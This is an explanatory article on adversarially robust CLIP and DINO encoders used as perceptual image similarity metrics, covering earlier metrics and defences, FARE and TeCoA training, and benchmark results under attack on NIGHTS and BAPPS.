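# Adversarially robust CLIP encoders as image similarity metrics: the work of Croce, Schlarmann, Singh and Hein

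## What image similarity metrics measure and how they are fooled

A perceptual similarity metric takes two images and returns a score for how alike they look, and the score should match human judgement. Engineers use these metrics to assess compressed or generated images, find near-copies in large collections, and filter unwanted material out of training data. Recent metrics use neural networks and share a weakness of those networks. An attacker can compute a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the score badly wrong.

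Francesco Croce (EPFL) and Christian Schlarmann, Naman Deep Singh and Matthias Hein (University of Tübingen) studied this weakness in CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar outputs. They first presented the work at the FM-Wild workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2024). A fuller version, retitled *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), followed that April in Copenhagen at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure machine learning. The four retrained CLIP's image encoder to resist such changes, which made the resulting metric much harder to fool. The metric also agreed better with human judgments on unchanged images, even though robust training usually lowers accuracy on them. For one encoder, they measured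 a rise in agreement from 87.2% to 90.6% on unchanged images and from 0% to 74.3% under attack.

### From pixels to network features

The oldest metrics compare pixels. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the largest possible signal with the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values. It treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours, so it can miss blur. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) points out that blurring changes the look of an image a lot but its pixel values only a little. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and averages the results over the image.

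LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a metric by Zhang and colleagues, compares two images by their activations at several layers of an image classifier such as AlexNet. It scales the activation vector at each position to length one and multiplies each channel by a learned weight. It then averages the squared differences between the two images over positions and sums them over layers to get the squared distance. Human judgements influence only the channel weights, because the classifier learned its features from ordinary labelled photographs.

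The judgements came from BAPPS, a dataset the same team collected, and followed a format long used in psychology, two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). A person sees a reference image and two altered versions of it, and picks the version that is more similar to the reference. A metric picks the version with the smaller distance to the reference, and its score is how often its choice matches the human one, so random guessing scores 50%.

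BAPPS holds about 484,000 such judgements on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The distortions include noise, blur, shifts and compression, artefacts of neural networks, and the output of real programs for tasks such as deblurring and colourisation. Zhang and colleagues kept the patches small so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than meaning. People often disagree on these patches, so a metric's score on each one is the share of people who made the same choice. If four people out of five chose one patch, a metric that also chooses it scores 0.8, and a person drawn at random from that group would expect 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²). Good BAPPS scores are therefore around 70%. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) lists scores on the full validation set of 63.2% for plain Euclidean distance between pixels, 63.1% for SSIM and 69.8% for LPIPS. *Not Too Generative,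 Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses BAPPS as its test of low-level similarity.

A patch that small shows little about pose, layout or the number of objects. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second 2AFC dataset, NIGHTS, to cover these properties. The team used Stable Diffusion to generate 100,000 image triplets, each from a single prompt. They showed the triplets to crowd workers over ten rounds and dropped a triplet once its vote split. This left 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes each, and the team set aside 2,120 of them for testing.

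That filter removed four-fifths of the original triplets and kept only those on which everybody agreed, so a high NIGHTS score means success on clear cases. Human faces appear in fewer than 0.5% of the images, because Fu and colleagues removed categories such as "man" and "baby" that the generator tended to draw badly.

DreamSim, the metric from the same paper, concatenates the embeddings, or vectors, that three encoders produce from an image: CLIP, its open reimplementation OpenCLIP, and DINO, which was trained on images alone. Fu and colleagues tuned the encoders on NIGHTS with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small added matrices, here about 0.67% of each model's parameters. The training penalised every triplet in which the image people had chosen was not closer to the reference than the other image by at least 0.05.

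On the NIGHTS test set, PSNR scored 57.1% and SSIM 57.3%, barely better than guessing. LPIPS scored 70.7%, untuned CLIP between 81.8% and 83.1% depending on the model, and DINO up to 90.1%. The three encoders together reached 90.8% without tuning and 96.2% after tuning, as DreamSim. Croce and colleagues tabulate only a hardened variant of LPIPS, which scored 71.6%. Since plain LPIPS scored 70.7%, the variant's low score seems to reflect a limit of LPIPS itself rather than an effect of the hardening.

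*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) describes the evaluation of scenes rendered from new viewpoints as still heavily reliant on the older metrics PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. It recommends DreamSim, partly because DreamSim reacts less to pixel-level corruptions that people cannot see. Those corruptions arise by accident, so this result does not show that DreamSim also resists changes computed to fool it.

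### Angles between embeddings, and a flipped choice

To compare two images with CLIP, take their embeddings, scale each to length one, and form the inner product. This is the cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = ⟨φ(a), φ(b)⟩ / (‖φ(a)‖ · ‖φ(b)‖)

Here φ is the image encoder. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Croce and colleagues turn it into a distance, d(a, b) = √(1 − sim(a, b)). The squared Euclidean distance between embeddings scaled to length one is 2 − 2·sim(a, b), so d is their Euclidean distance divided by √2.

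The square root makes d satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For three directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the direct distance is 1 with or without the root. The two short steps add up to 1.08 with the root but only 0.59 without it, which breaks the rule. Even with the root, d is only a pseudometric, because two different images can have the same embedding direction and so be at distance zero. DreamSim uses 1 − sim without the root, which makes no difference in a 2AFC task because both versions put the candidates in the same order.

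An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong output, and a perturbation budget caps its size. Croce and colleagues use two kinds of budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or 8/255, each colour value may change by at most 4 or 8 of the 255 steps in its range. Under an ℓ2 budget of 3, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most 3, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A change of length 3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by about two steps, while moving every value by four steps gives a length of about 6.1.

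A two-dimensional example shows what such a change does. The reference has the embedding (1, 0), and the two candidates have (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All three have length one, so the candidates' similarities to the reference are 0.8 and 0.6, and the metric ranks the first candidate closer, as people do. If someone perturbs the reference image so that its embedding moves to (0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the first candidate becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its similarity to the second becomes 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0. Both similarities rise, but only their order matters. The metric now ranks the second candidate closer, although the reference looks the same to a person as before.

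An attacker changes an image's embedding by changing its pixels, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD treats the two similarities as the outputs of a classifier and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, limits the total change to the allowed budget, and repeats. Croce and colleagues perturb the reference image because that changes both similarities at once and resembles doctoring a picture to get it past a filter.

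### Attacks on existing metrics

Ghildyal and Liu ran the first systematic study of such attacks across many metrics. They used the 12,227 BAPPS samples on which all human judges agreed. In each sample, they perturbed the candidate that the metric ranked closer to the reference and counted how often the order flipped. Their PGD limit of 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 3.8/255 on the scale used above. They also tried a one-pixel attack, which searches for a single pixel to change using only the metric's scores.

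| Metric | Agreement with people before attack | Correct choices flipped by PGD | Correct choices flipped by one pixel | Still correct after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (ℓ2) | 79.7% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

The last column is calculated from Ghildyal and Liu's counts. LPIPS is the best of the five metrics on clean patches but the worst under PGD, where it does much worse than a plain pixel difference. DISTS, a learned metric that compares image-wide statistics of network features, kept most of its judgements under PGD but lost two-thirds of them under an attack that changed one pixel out of 4,096. The ranking depends on the attack, and no metric in the table withstood both.

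An attacker can fool a metric without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 images that fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS by shifting pixels slightly sideways, added ten PGD steps, and tested the resulting images on other metrics. The attack reversed 28% of the rankings that the VGG version of LPIPS had originally got right, compared with 21% for DISTS and 9% for pixel distance.

DreamSim is a newer metric, but it can also be fooled. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) perturbed the reference images of NIGHTS. DreamSim's score fell from 96.2% to 46.3% with perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5, to 16.7% at length 1 and to 0.9% at length 2. *LipSim* also attacked the distance directly on 500 ImageNet photographs. Perturbations of length 1 raised the average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, a distance otherwise found between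 pictures of different things.

### Two earlier defences

The same group at New York University had already tried to make LPIPS more robust in *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023), using adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers. At each training step, they computed the perturbation of one candidate patch that most increased the metric's error, then adjusted the metric to reduce that error. The training adjusts the channel weights of LPIPS and a small network that turns distances into predicted votes. It leaves the AlexNet features unchanged, which probably limits how much it can achieve.

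Averaged over the six parts of BAPPS, R-LPIPS scored 69.2% on unchanged patches, compared with 69.8% for LPIPS. Under an 8/255 attack on one candidate, R-LPIPS scored 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%. The gain is clearer for the distance between an image and its perturbed copy. With changes of up to 0.05 per colour value, the LPIPS distance exceeded 0.5 for nearly all ImageNet test images, a difference that earlier work had treated as visible to people. The R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS.

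LipSim, the group's second attempt, changes the network itself. Its encoder f is 1-Lipschitz, so its output never changes by more than its input: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ for every image x and perturbation δ. The design of each layer ensures this. CLIP and DINO lack this property, so Ghazanfari and colleagues used distillation to train a new network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet pictures. They then scaled its outputs to length one and tuned it on NIGHTS.

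If the encoder f is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation δ of x changes the distance 1 − ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ by at most ‖δ‖. The size of the change is |⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y)⟩|, which is at most ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ because f(y) has length one, and that is at most ‖δ‖ because f is 1-Lipschitz. The same argument gives a safe radius for a 2AFC choice, equal to the difference between the two similarities divided by the distance between the two candidates' embeddings. In the example above, the difference is 0.2 and the candidates lie 0.283 apart, so the radius is 0.707. If a 1-Lipschitz encoder had produced those embeddings, no change to the reference image shorter than 0.707 could flip the choice.

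That last clause separates guaranteed (or certified) robustness from measured robustness. A guarantee gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, often a low one, while a measurement gives an upper bound, because a better attack can only reduce it. The two are far apart for the version of LipSim that scored 85.6% on unchanged triplets. The proof covers 62.9% of the NIGHTS test set at a length of 0.14 and only 11.2% at 0.42, yet the metric still answered 82.9% correctly under an actual attack of length 0.5, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. The proof also applies only to ℓ2 length, and a change of 4/255 in every colour value is more than ten times longer than the largest radius in the certified results.

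The evidence that R-LPIPS is robust is only empirical, and a different attack produced a much lower score. Its developers measured 62.4% on BAPPS at 8/255, but Croce and colleagues measured 7.0% when they attacked the reference image with a different algorithm and half the budget.

In earlier work from Hein's group, *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) used LPIPS for a different kind of guarantee. Its classifier gives each image the label of the closest stored example, as measured by LPIPS, and the paper proves that changing an image by less than a computed LPIPS distance cannot alter its label. The guarantee covers an invisible perturbation only if the perturbation's LPIPS distance is below that bound.

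LipSim's guarantee reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. On unchanged NIGHTS triplets, it scored 85.6%, while its teacher DreamSim scored 96.2%. Croce and colleagues considered losses of this kind large enough to question the practical use of both defences.

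## Training a CLIP encoder to resist perturbations

Croce and colleagues kept the architecture of CLIP's image encoder and retrained its weights using two existing adversarial training methods, TeCoA and FARE. By contrast, R-LPIPS leaves its image features unchanged, and LipSim replaces the whole network.

### The inner search and the outer update

Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

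minimise over φ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(φ, xᵢ + δ)

Here φ is the encoder, xᵢ a training image, δ a perturbation, ε the budget and L a loss, which grows as the encoder's output gets worse. The inner problem is an attack, in which PGD searches for the perturbations to each batch of images that most raise the current encoder's loss. The outer problem is ordinary training, in which the perturbations stay fixed while the weights take a small step that lowers the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs a new search because the update has changed which perturbations raise the loss most.

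The search only approximates the true maximum. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which introduced FARE, used ten PGD steps per image in training and at least 100 to test the finished encoders. The strongest attacks take too much computation to run at every training step, as Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustness in Both Domains*, and training against faster PGD attacks also gives resistance to stronger ones.

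### The TeCoA loss and the FARE loss

Mao and colleagues proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. It builds on CLIP's ability to classify images without further training. The text encoder ψ embeds one prompt per class, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, and the predicted class is the one whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. TeCoA uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. With fₖ(x) for the similarity between image x and prompt k, and y for the correct class, the loss is

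L_TeCoA(x, y) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp f_y(x + δ) / Σₖ exp fₖ(x + δ) )

The fraction is the correct prompt's score divided by the total over all prompts. A perturbation that favours a wrong class shrinks the fraction and so raises the loss. Training changes only the image encoder and leaves the prompt embeddings fixed.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this loss. It uses only the ImageNet prompts, so training can badly distort an image's relation to every other text. It also depends only on an embedding's direction, so the length can change arbitrarily, which harms systems that use CLIP's embeddings without scaling them to unit length. Cosine similarity ignores length, so only the distortion of directions could affect a metric based on it.

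FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses neither labels nor prompts:

L_FARE(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

The first term, φ_orig(x), is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image and serves as a fixed target. The second is the new encoder's embedding of the perturbed image. The loss is the squared distance between them at the worst perturbation the search finds. The two encoders are identical at the start of training, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, and PGD has to start from a random perturbation to get a nonzero gradient.

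Because the budget includes δ = 0, a small FARE loss also means that the new encoder embeds the clean image almost as the original did. This keeps it compatible with CLIP's text encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that, for any text, the cosine similarity between image and text changes by at most 2·‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖ / ‖φ_orig(x)‖. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1. FARE's loss doesn't use the text encoder, so FARE can also train DINO, which has no text encoder and so can't be trained with TeCoA.

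Schlarmann and colleagues tested this compatibility by swapping encoders inside LLaVA, a model that passes CLIP's image embeddings to a language model, without retraining anything else. On clean images, LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks was 76.2 with the original CLIP, 65.0 with a FARE encoder and 55.2 with a TeCoA encoder, the latter two both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0, respectively. FARE preserved more of CLIP's usefulness than TeCoA did, but it still lowered LLaVA's average on clean images by 11 points.

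### From stable embeddings to a stable metric

Neither loss mentions similarity between two images. A short derivation connects them to the 2AFC task. Let r be the embedding of the reference image and u₁ and u₂ those of the candidates, all scaled to length one, with u₁ the closer candidate. The margin of the choice is

m = ⟨r, u₁⟩ − ⟨r, u₂⟩ = ⟨r, u₁ − u₂⟩

If a perturbation moves r to r′, the margin becomes m + ⟨r′ − r, u₁ − u₂⟩. An inner product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the margin falls by at most ‖r′ − r‖ · ‖u₁ − u₂‖. To flip the choice, the attacker therefore needs

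‖r′ − r‖ ≥ m / ‖u₁ − u₂‖

This is the same quotient as LipSim's safe radius, which is about 0.71 in the two-dimensional example. The attack in that example moved the reference embedding by 0.89, which exceeds the radius.

FARE limits how far r can move. Suppose the new encoder's embedding of the reference stays within a distance D of the original encoder's clean embedding for every perturbation within the budget. The new encoder's clean and perturbed embeddings are then at most 2D apart, and at most 4D/ℓ apart after scaling to length one, where ℓ is the length of the new clean embedding. With ℓ = 10 and D = 1, r moves by at most 0.4, so the choice in the example cannot flip. If D is 2 instead, the limit rises to 0.8 and the choice could flip.

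Training lowers the average squared distance over ImageNet images for the perturbations that ten PGD steps find, but it does not guarantee a value of D. A longer search may find a worse perturbation, and images from outside ImageNet may be less stable. FARE encoders lack LipSim's 1-Lipschitz property, so their robustness can only be tested with attacks. TeCoA training targets stability less directly, because its loss keeps embeddings steady only as far as the ImageNet prompts require. Even so, TeCoA encoders are harder to fool than FARE encoders in most 2AFC tests.

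### Recipe and checkpoints

Croce and colleagues started with three similarly sized CLIP image encoders from the OpenCLIP library. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches 32 or 16 pixels wide. ConvNeXt-B uses convolutions, small filters that slide across the image. All three had already been trained on LAION-2B, about two billion image–caption pairs from the web.

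The team trained each encoder with FARE and, separately, with TeCoA, for two full passes over ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They call the results R-CLIP_F and R-CLIP_T. They also applied FARE to DINO with a ViT-B/16 backbone and to its successor DINOv2 with ViT-B/14, which gave R-DINO_F and R-DINOv2_F. For comparison, they included the larger ViT-L/14 encoders from the original FARE paper.

Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that such a run takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. Two passes over ImageNet process about 2.6 million images, or 0.02% of the 12.8 billion that CLIP processed in 32 passes over 400 million pairs. Each image takes roughly eleven times as much compute, because it requires ten attack steps and one weight update.

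TeCoA results from different papers may not be comparable because the training settings have changed. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the original version used a budget of 1/255, two PGD steps and ten epochs. That paper uses the later settings of ten steps and two epochs because they work better.

The trained encoders are available from the team's GitHub repository, perceptual-metrics. Repeating the training requires the matching OpenCLIP starting checkpoints, which include `CLIP-ViT-B-32-laion2B-s34B-b79K` and `CLIP-convnext_base_w-laion2B-s13B-b82K-augreg`. These encoders are easy to confuse with `fare2-clip`, an earlier checkpoint on Hugging Face. According to the model card by Schlarmann and colleagues, `fare2-clip` is a ViT-L/14 that was initialized from OpenAI's CLIP and trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255, half that used for the metric.

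Training with the smaller perturbation budget preserves more accuracy on clean images. For ViT-L/14, average accuracy over 13 datasets other than ImageNet was 73.1% for the original CLIP, 67.0% after FARE at 2/255 and 61.1% after FARE at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, accuracy was 20.5% for the encoder trained at 2/255 and 32.4% for the one trained at 4/255.

### The price in classification accuracy

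Croce and colleagues ran the same classification test on the encoders behind their metric. They measured accuracy under attack at perturbations of 4/255, and all figures are percentages.

| Backbone | Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Original CLIP | 66.1 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | FARE | 55.4 | 16.3 | 53.8 | 21.2 |
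| ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 58.3 | 25.8 | 46.8 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Original CLIP | 70.1 | 0.0 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | FARE | 61.2 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | TeCoA | 64.0 | 31.9 | 51.5 | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Original CLIP | 71.8 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 62.6 | 23.4 | 60.2 | 28.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 67.1 | 35.3 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Every retrained encoder classifies clean images less accurately than its original. TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet labels, loses less accuracy than FARE on ImageNet but more on the other datasets. For ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA lowers accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet and 15.4 on the other datasets, while FARE lowers it by 9.2 and 11.4. Both transformers show the same pattern. FARE's smaller loss outside ImageNet is consistent with its better results in image retrieval.

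The averages combine very different results on individual datasets. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests of ViT-L/14, FARE at 4/255 raised accuracy on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, from 83.3% to 84.7%. On a dataset of car models, FARE lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 63.8%, and TeCoA to 37.9%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and 22.5% with TeCoA. It is therefore worth testing these encoders on satellite pictures or near-identical products before using them to compare such images.

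### Later work on the same training step

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP less expressive and that developers should use it sparingly. They added random noise to clean images and measured how far the embeddings moved relative to their length. The embeddings of fine-tuned encoders moved much less than those of the original CLIP. They interpret this as a loss of sensitivity to fine detail.

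Xing and colleagues propose a defence that needs no training. When an image arrives, the defender perturbs it to push its embedding away from its current position, which often undoes an attack. Averaged over 16 classification datasets, this raised the original CLIP's accuracy under a 1/255 attack from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 59.8%. The attacker knew the model but not the defence, and they acknowledge that attackers who know about such defences can often get around them. The defence also added 13.9 points to a FARE encoder but only 2.5 to a TeCoA encoder, which they take as a sign that FARE preserves more expressiveness.

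The noise test is weak evidence of harm to a similarity metric. According to the margin argument, the embedding should barely move under faint noise, and people hardly notice such noise either. The drop in classification accuracy is better evidence that something useful was lost. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the method itself, because Xing and colleagues trained their own FARE and TeCoA encoders on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, with two PGD steps. Their FARE encoder trained at 4/255 averaged 3.7% accuracy under a 4/255 attack, while Croce and colleagues' weakest FARE encoder averaged 21.2% at that budget on a partly different list of datasets. Xing and colleagues tested only classification, so their results don't show whether the lost detail matters for judging similarity.

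Abad Rocamora and colleagues, including three of FARE's four creators (Schlarmann, Singh and Hein), extended FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder and called the method LEAF.

LEAF changes one character of a caption at a time, looks for the change that moves the text embedding furthest, and trains the encoder to keep the perturbed caption's embedding close to the original. To limit the search, it tries 50 random positions, picks the most damaging, and then tries 50 random characters there. It also excludes changes that create a new English word, since those can alter the meaning.

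On a news-classification test, LEAF raised accuracy under one-character attacks from 44.5% to 63.3%. FARE and LEAF both keep their encoder's outputs close to CLIP's original embeddings, so developers can train the image and text encoders separately and still use them together. LEAF doesn't affect image similarity metrics, because they don't use the text encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead tested it on classification, text–image retrieval, image generation and recovering text from embeddings.

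Training an encoder to match CLIP's original embeddings may also limit how robust it can become, as Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They compared a retrained FARE encoder with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size trained adversarially on web-scale image–text data. Inside LLaVA, under their strongest attack at 8/255, the FARE encoder averaged 13.0 on captioning and 14.2% on question answering, while AdvXLCLIP-L averaged 41.6 and 25.9%. AdvXLCLIP-L also did better on clean images.

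The two encoders differ in both the amount of training data and the constraint, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Another result in the same study suggests that removing the constraint is not enough. A smaller encoder, adversarially trained only on ImageNet and with no connection to CLIP, averaged only 7.3 on captioning and 10.1% on question answering under that attack. Malik and colleagues tested captioning, question answering, jailbreaks and hallucination, but not image similarity. A similarity metric does not need to stay compatible with a text encoder or a language model, so large-scale adversarial training without FARE's constraint is an obvious candidate for producing a better metric.

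## Testing the metric against human judgements, with and without attack

Croce and colleagues first tested the retrained encoders zero-shot, meaning without any training on human similarity judgements, and then again after tuning them on NIGHTS. In both cases, the attacker changes only the reference image and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise over δ within the budget: −log( exp s_y / (exp s₁ + exp s₂) )

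Here s₁ and s₂ are the perturbed reference's similarities to the two candidates, and y is the candidate people chose. The expression grows as the perturbed reference becomes more similar to the other candidate relative to the chosen one. The search runs 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

The encoders were trained with the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 but not with the ℓ2 budget of 3, so the ℓ2 attack represents attacks that a defender did not plan for. Robust accuracy is the share of questions still answered correctly after the attack. Random guessing would score 50% under any budget because an attacker cannot influence it, so a robust accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing.

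### Results on NIGHTS

All figures are percentages of the NIGHTS test set. The CLIP encoders are ConvNeXt-B.

| Metric | Clean | ℓ∞ (4/255) | ℓ2 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-CLIP_F | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| R-CLIP_T | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| R-CLIP_F with LoRA | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 |
| DreamSim ensemble | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LipSim (margin 0.5) | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |

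Zero-shot R-CLIP_T, a single encoder, agrees with people more often than DreamSim's three encoders do before tuning (90.8%). It also beats LipSim, the most robust earlier metric, by 49.1 points under the ℓ∞ attack and 25.4 under the ℓ2 attack.

Robust training raised clean agreement for every encoder the team tried. The four CLIP encoders gained between 3.4 and 7.4 points, and DINOv2 gained 2.7, from 85.7% to 88.4%. DINO rose from 90.2% to 90.9%, a difference of about 15 of the 2,120 test triplets, which could easily be chance. DINO was already the best of the untuned encoders, so it may have had less room to improve.

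Both training methods use ImageNet pictures, so the gain might have come from familiarity with ImageNet's categories. The NIGHTS test set separates categories inside ImageNet from those outside it, and R-CLIP_F gained 3.5 points on the first group and 3.2 on the second. Robustness transferred less well, with R-CLIP_F scoring 78.3% on the ImageNet categories and 69.1% on the others under the ℓ∞ attack.

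FARE's gain must come from the adversarial part of its training, because without perturbations the encoder would not change. The cause of TeCoA's gain is less clear, because TeCoA also trains the encoder on ImageNet labels, and Croce and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on those labels.

### Tuning on human choices

The team then tuned the encoders on the NIGHTS training triplets with LoRA, following DreamSim's recipe and using only unperturbed images. This removes most of the robust encoders' advantage on clean images. With a ConvNeXt-B backbone, ordinary CLIP rises to 95.4%, R-CLIP_F to 95.3% and R-CLIP_T to 95.0%. FARE keeps a small lead over ordinary CLIP on the two transformer backbones, with 95.3% against 94.8% for ViT-B/32 and 95.7% against 94.5% for ViT-B/16. A robust encoder therefore offers little benefit to someone who can tune on human judgements and expects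 no attacks.

After tuning, the encoders differ mainly under attack. Tuned CLIP still scores 0.0%, while R-CLIP_F improves from 74.3% to 85.6% under the ℓ∞ attack and from 66.1% to 81.6% under the ℓ2 attack. It is odd that training on clean images makes a metric more robust. Croce and colleagues speculate that NIGHTS is easy enough for the tuned metric to rely on a few relevant features, which robust training has already made stable. The margin may be another reason, because DreamSim's recipe penalises triplets in which the two similarities are too close, and a wider margin forces the attacker to move the reference embedding further.

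A lighter form of tuning supports both readings. When the team froze the encoder and trained only a small network on top of it, R-CLIP_F reached 92.5% on clean images and 78.2% under the ℓ∞ attack. This improved robustness by about a third as much as LoRA did.

### Weaker results on BAPPS

BAPPS is a harder test for these encoders because its patches differ in low-level distortion rather than in content. The team enlarged the patches from 64 to 224 pixels a side before attacking them, which gives the attacker about twelve times as many values to change. They computed robust scores on 1,000 examples from each of the dataset's six parts.

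| Metric | Clean | ℓ∞ (4/255) | ℓ2 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-CLIP_F, ConvNeXt-B | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| R-CLIP_T, ConvNeXt-B | 74.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| R-CLIP_F with LoRA, ConvNeXt-B | 74.9 | 30.2 | 20.1 |
| R-CLIP_T, ViT-B/32 | 74.1 | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| R-DINO_F, ViT-B/16 | 74.4 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| DreamSim ensemble | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LipSim (margin 0.2) | 74.0 | 4.2 | 12.7 |
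| LipSim (margin 0.5) | 73.1 | 5.8 | 15.1 |
| R-LPIPS | 72.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

The robust figures for LipSim come from the paper's appendix because the main comparison table contains an error. That table lists identical robust scores, 7.0 and 12.3, for LipSim (margin 0.5) and R-LPIPS, and scores of 5.8 and 15.1 for LipSim (margin 0.2). The appendix lists results for each of the six parts, and their averages match the figures above. Both LipSim rows in the main table evidently contain numbers from one row further down in the appendix.

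Croce and colleagues write that all their zero-shot robust encoders beat LipSim and R-LPIPS by large margins, in both clean and robust accuracy. That holds on NIGHTS under the ℓ∞ attack but not on BAPPS, where clean scores are nearly level and an untuned version of LipSim (74.2%) is slightly ahead of R-CLIP_F. Under the ℓ2 attack, R-CLIP_F falls below R-LPIPS and every version of LipSim. Of the ten robust encoders tested zero-shot, five score below LipSim's 15.1%. FARE's score depends heavily on the backbone. It is 16.5% with ViT-B/32 but only 8.7% with ViT-B/16 and 6.0% with ConvNeXt-B, which the team chose for the rest of the paper.

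Every robust score in the table is also far below 50%. Two distorted copies of one patch often lie at nearly the same distance from the original, so a small shift in the reference embedding can change which one is closer. The scores for the separate parts fit this explanation. Under the ℓ∞ attack, R-CLIP_F scores 36.4% on traditional distortions such as noise and blur, but 7.0% on the outputs of deblurring programs and 5.5% on those of frame interpolation, where the candidates tend to differ subtly.

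Without attack, R-CLIP_F improves on ordinary CLIP by 10.5 points on colourisation and 9.5 on deblurring, but by only 0.8 on traditional distortions.

BAPPS has a second task, which Croce and colleagues did not report. As *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* describes it, people judge whether a patch and a distorted copy look the same, and a good metric gives small distances to the pairs that people cannot tell apart. This task would suit these encoders better than the first, because robust training aims at almost exactly this behaviour.

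### Whether the robustness is real

A high score under attack can mean that the attack was poor. Some defences leave a model's weaknesses in place but make its gradients useless for finding them, a problem called gradient masking. Croce and colleagues ran three checks on the zero-shot ConvNeXt-B metrics.

They also ran the attack for more steps. R-CLIP_F's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 steps, and under the ℓ2 attack it fell from 66.1% at 100 steps to 65.6% at 1,000. They then allowed larger changes to the images, this time against R-CLIP_T, and its accuracy fell to zero. If accuracy had stayed high under changes large enough to replace the picture altogether, that would have shown the attack was faulty. They also ran Square Attack, which ignores gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help. With 5,000 tries per image against R-CLIP_F,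 it flipped no triplets beyond those APGD had already flipped.

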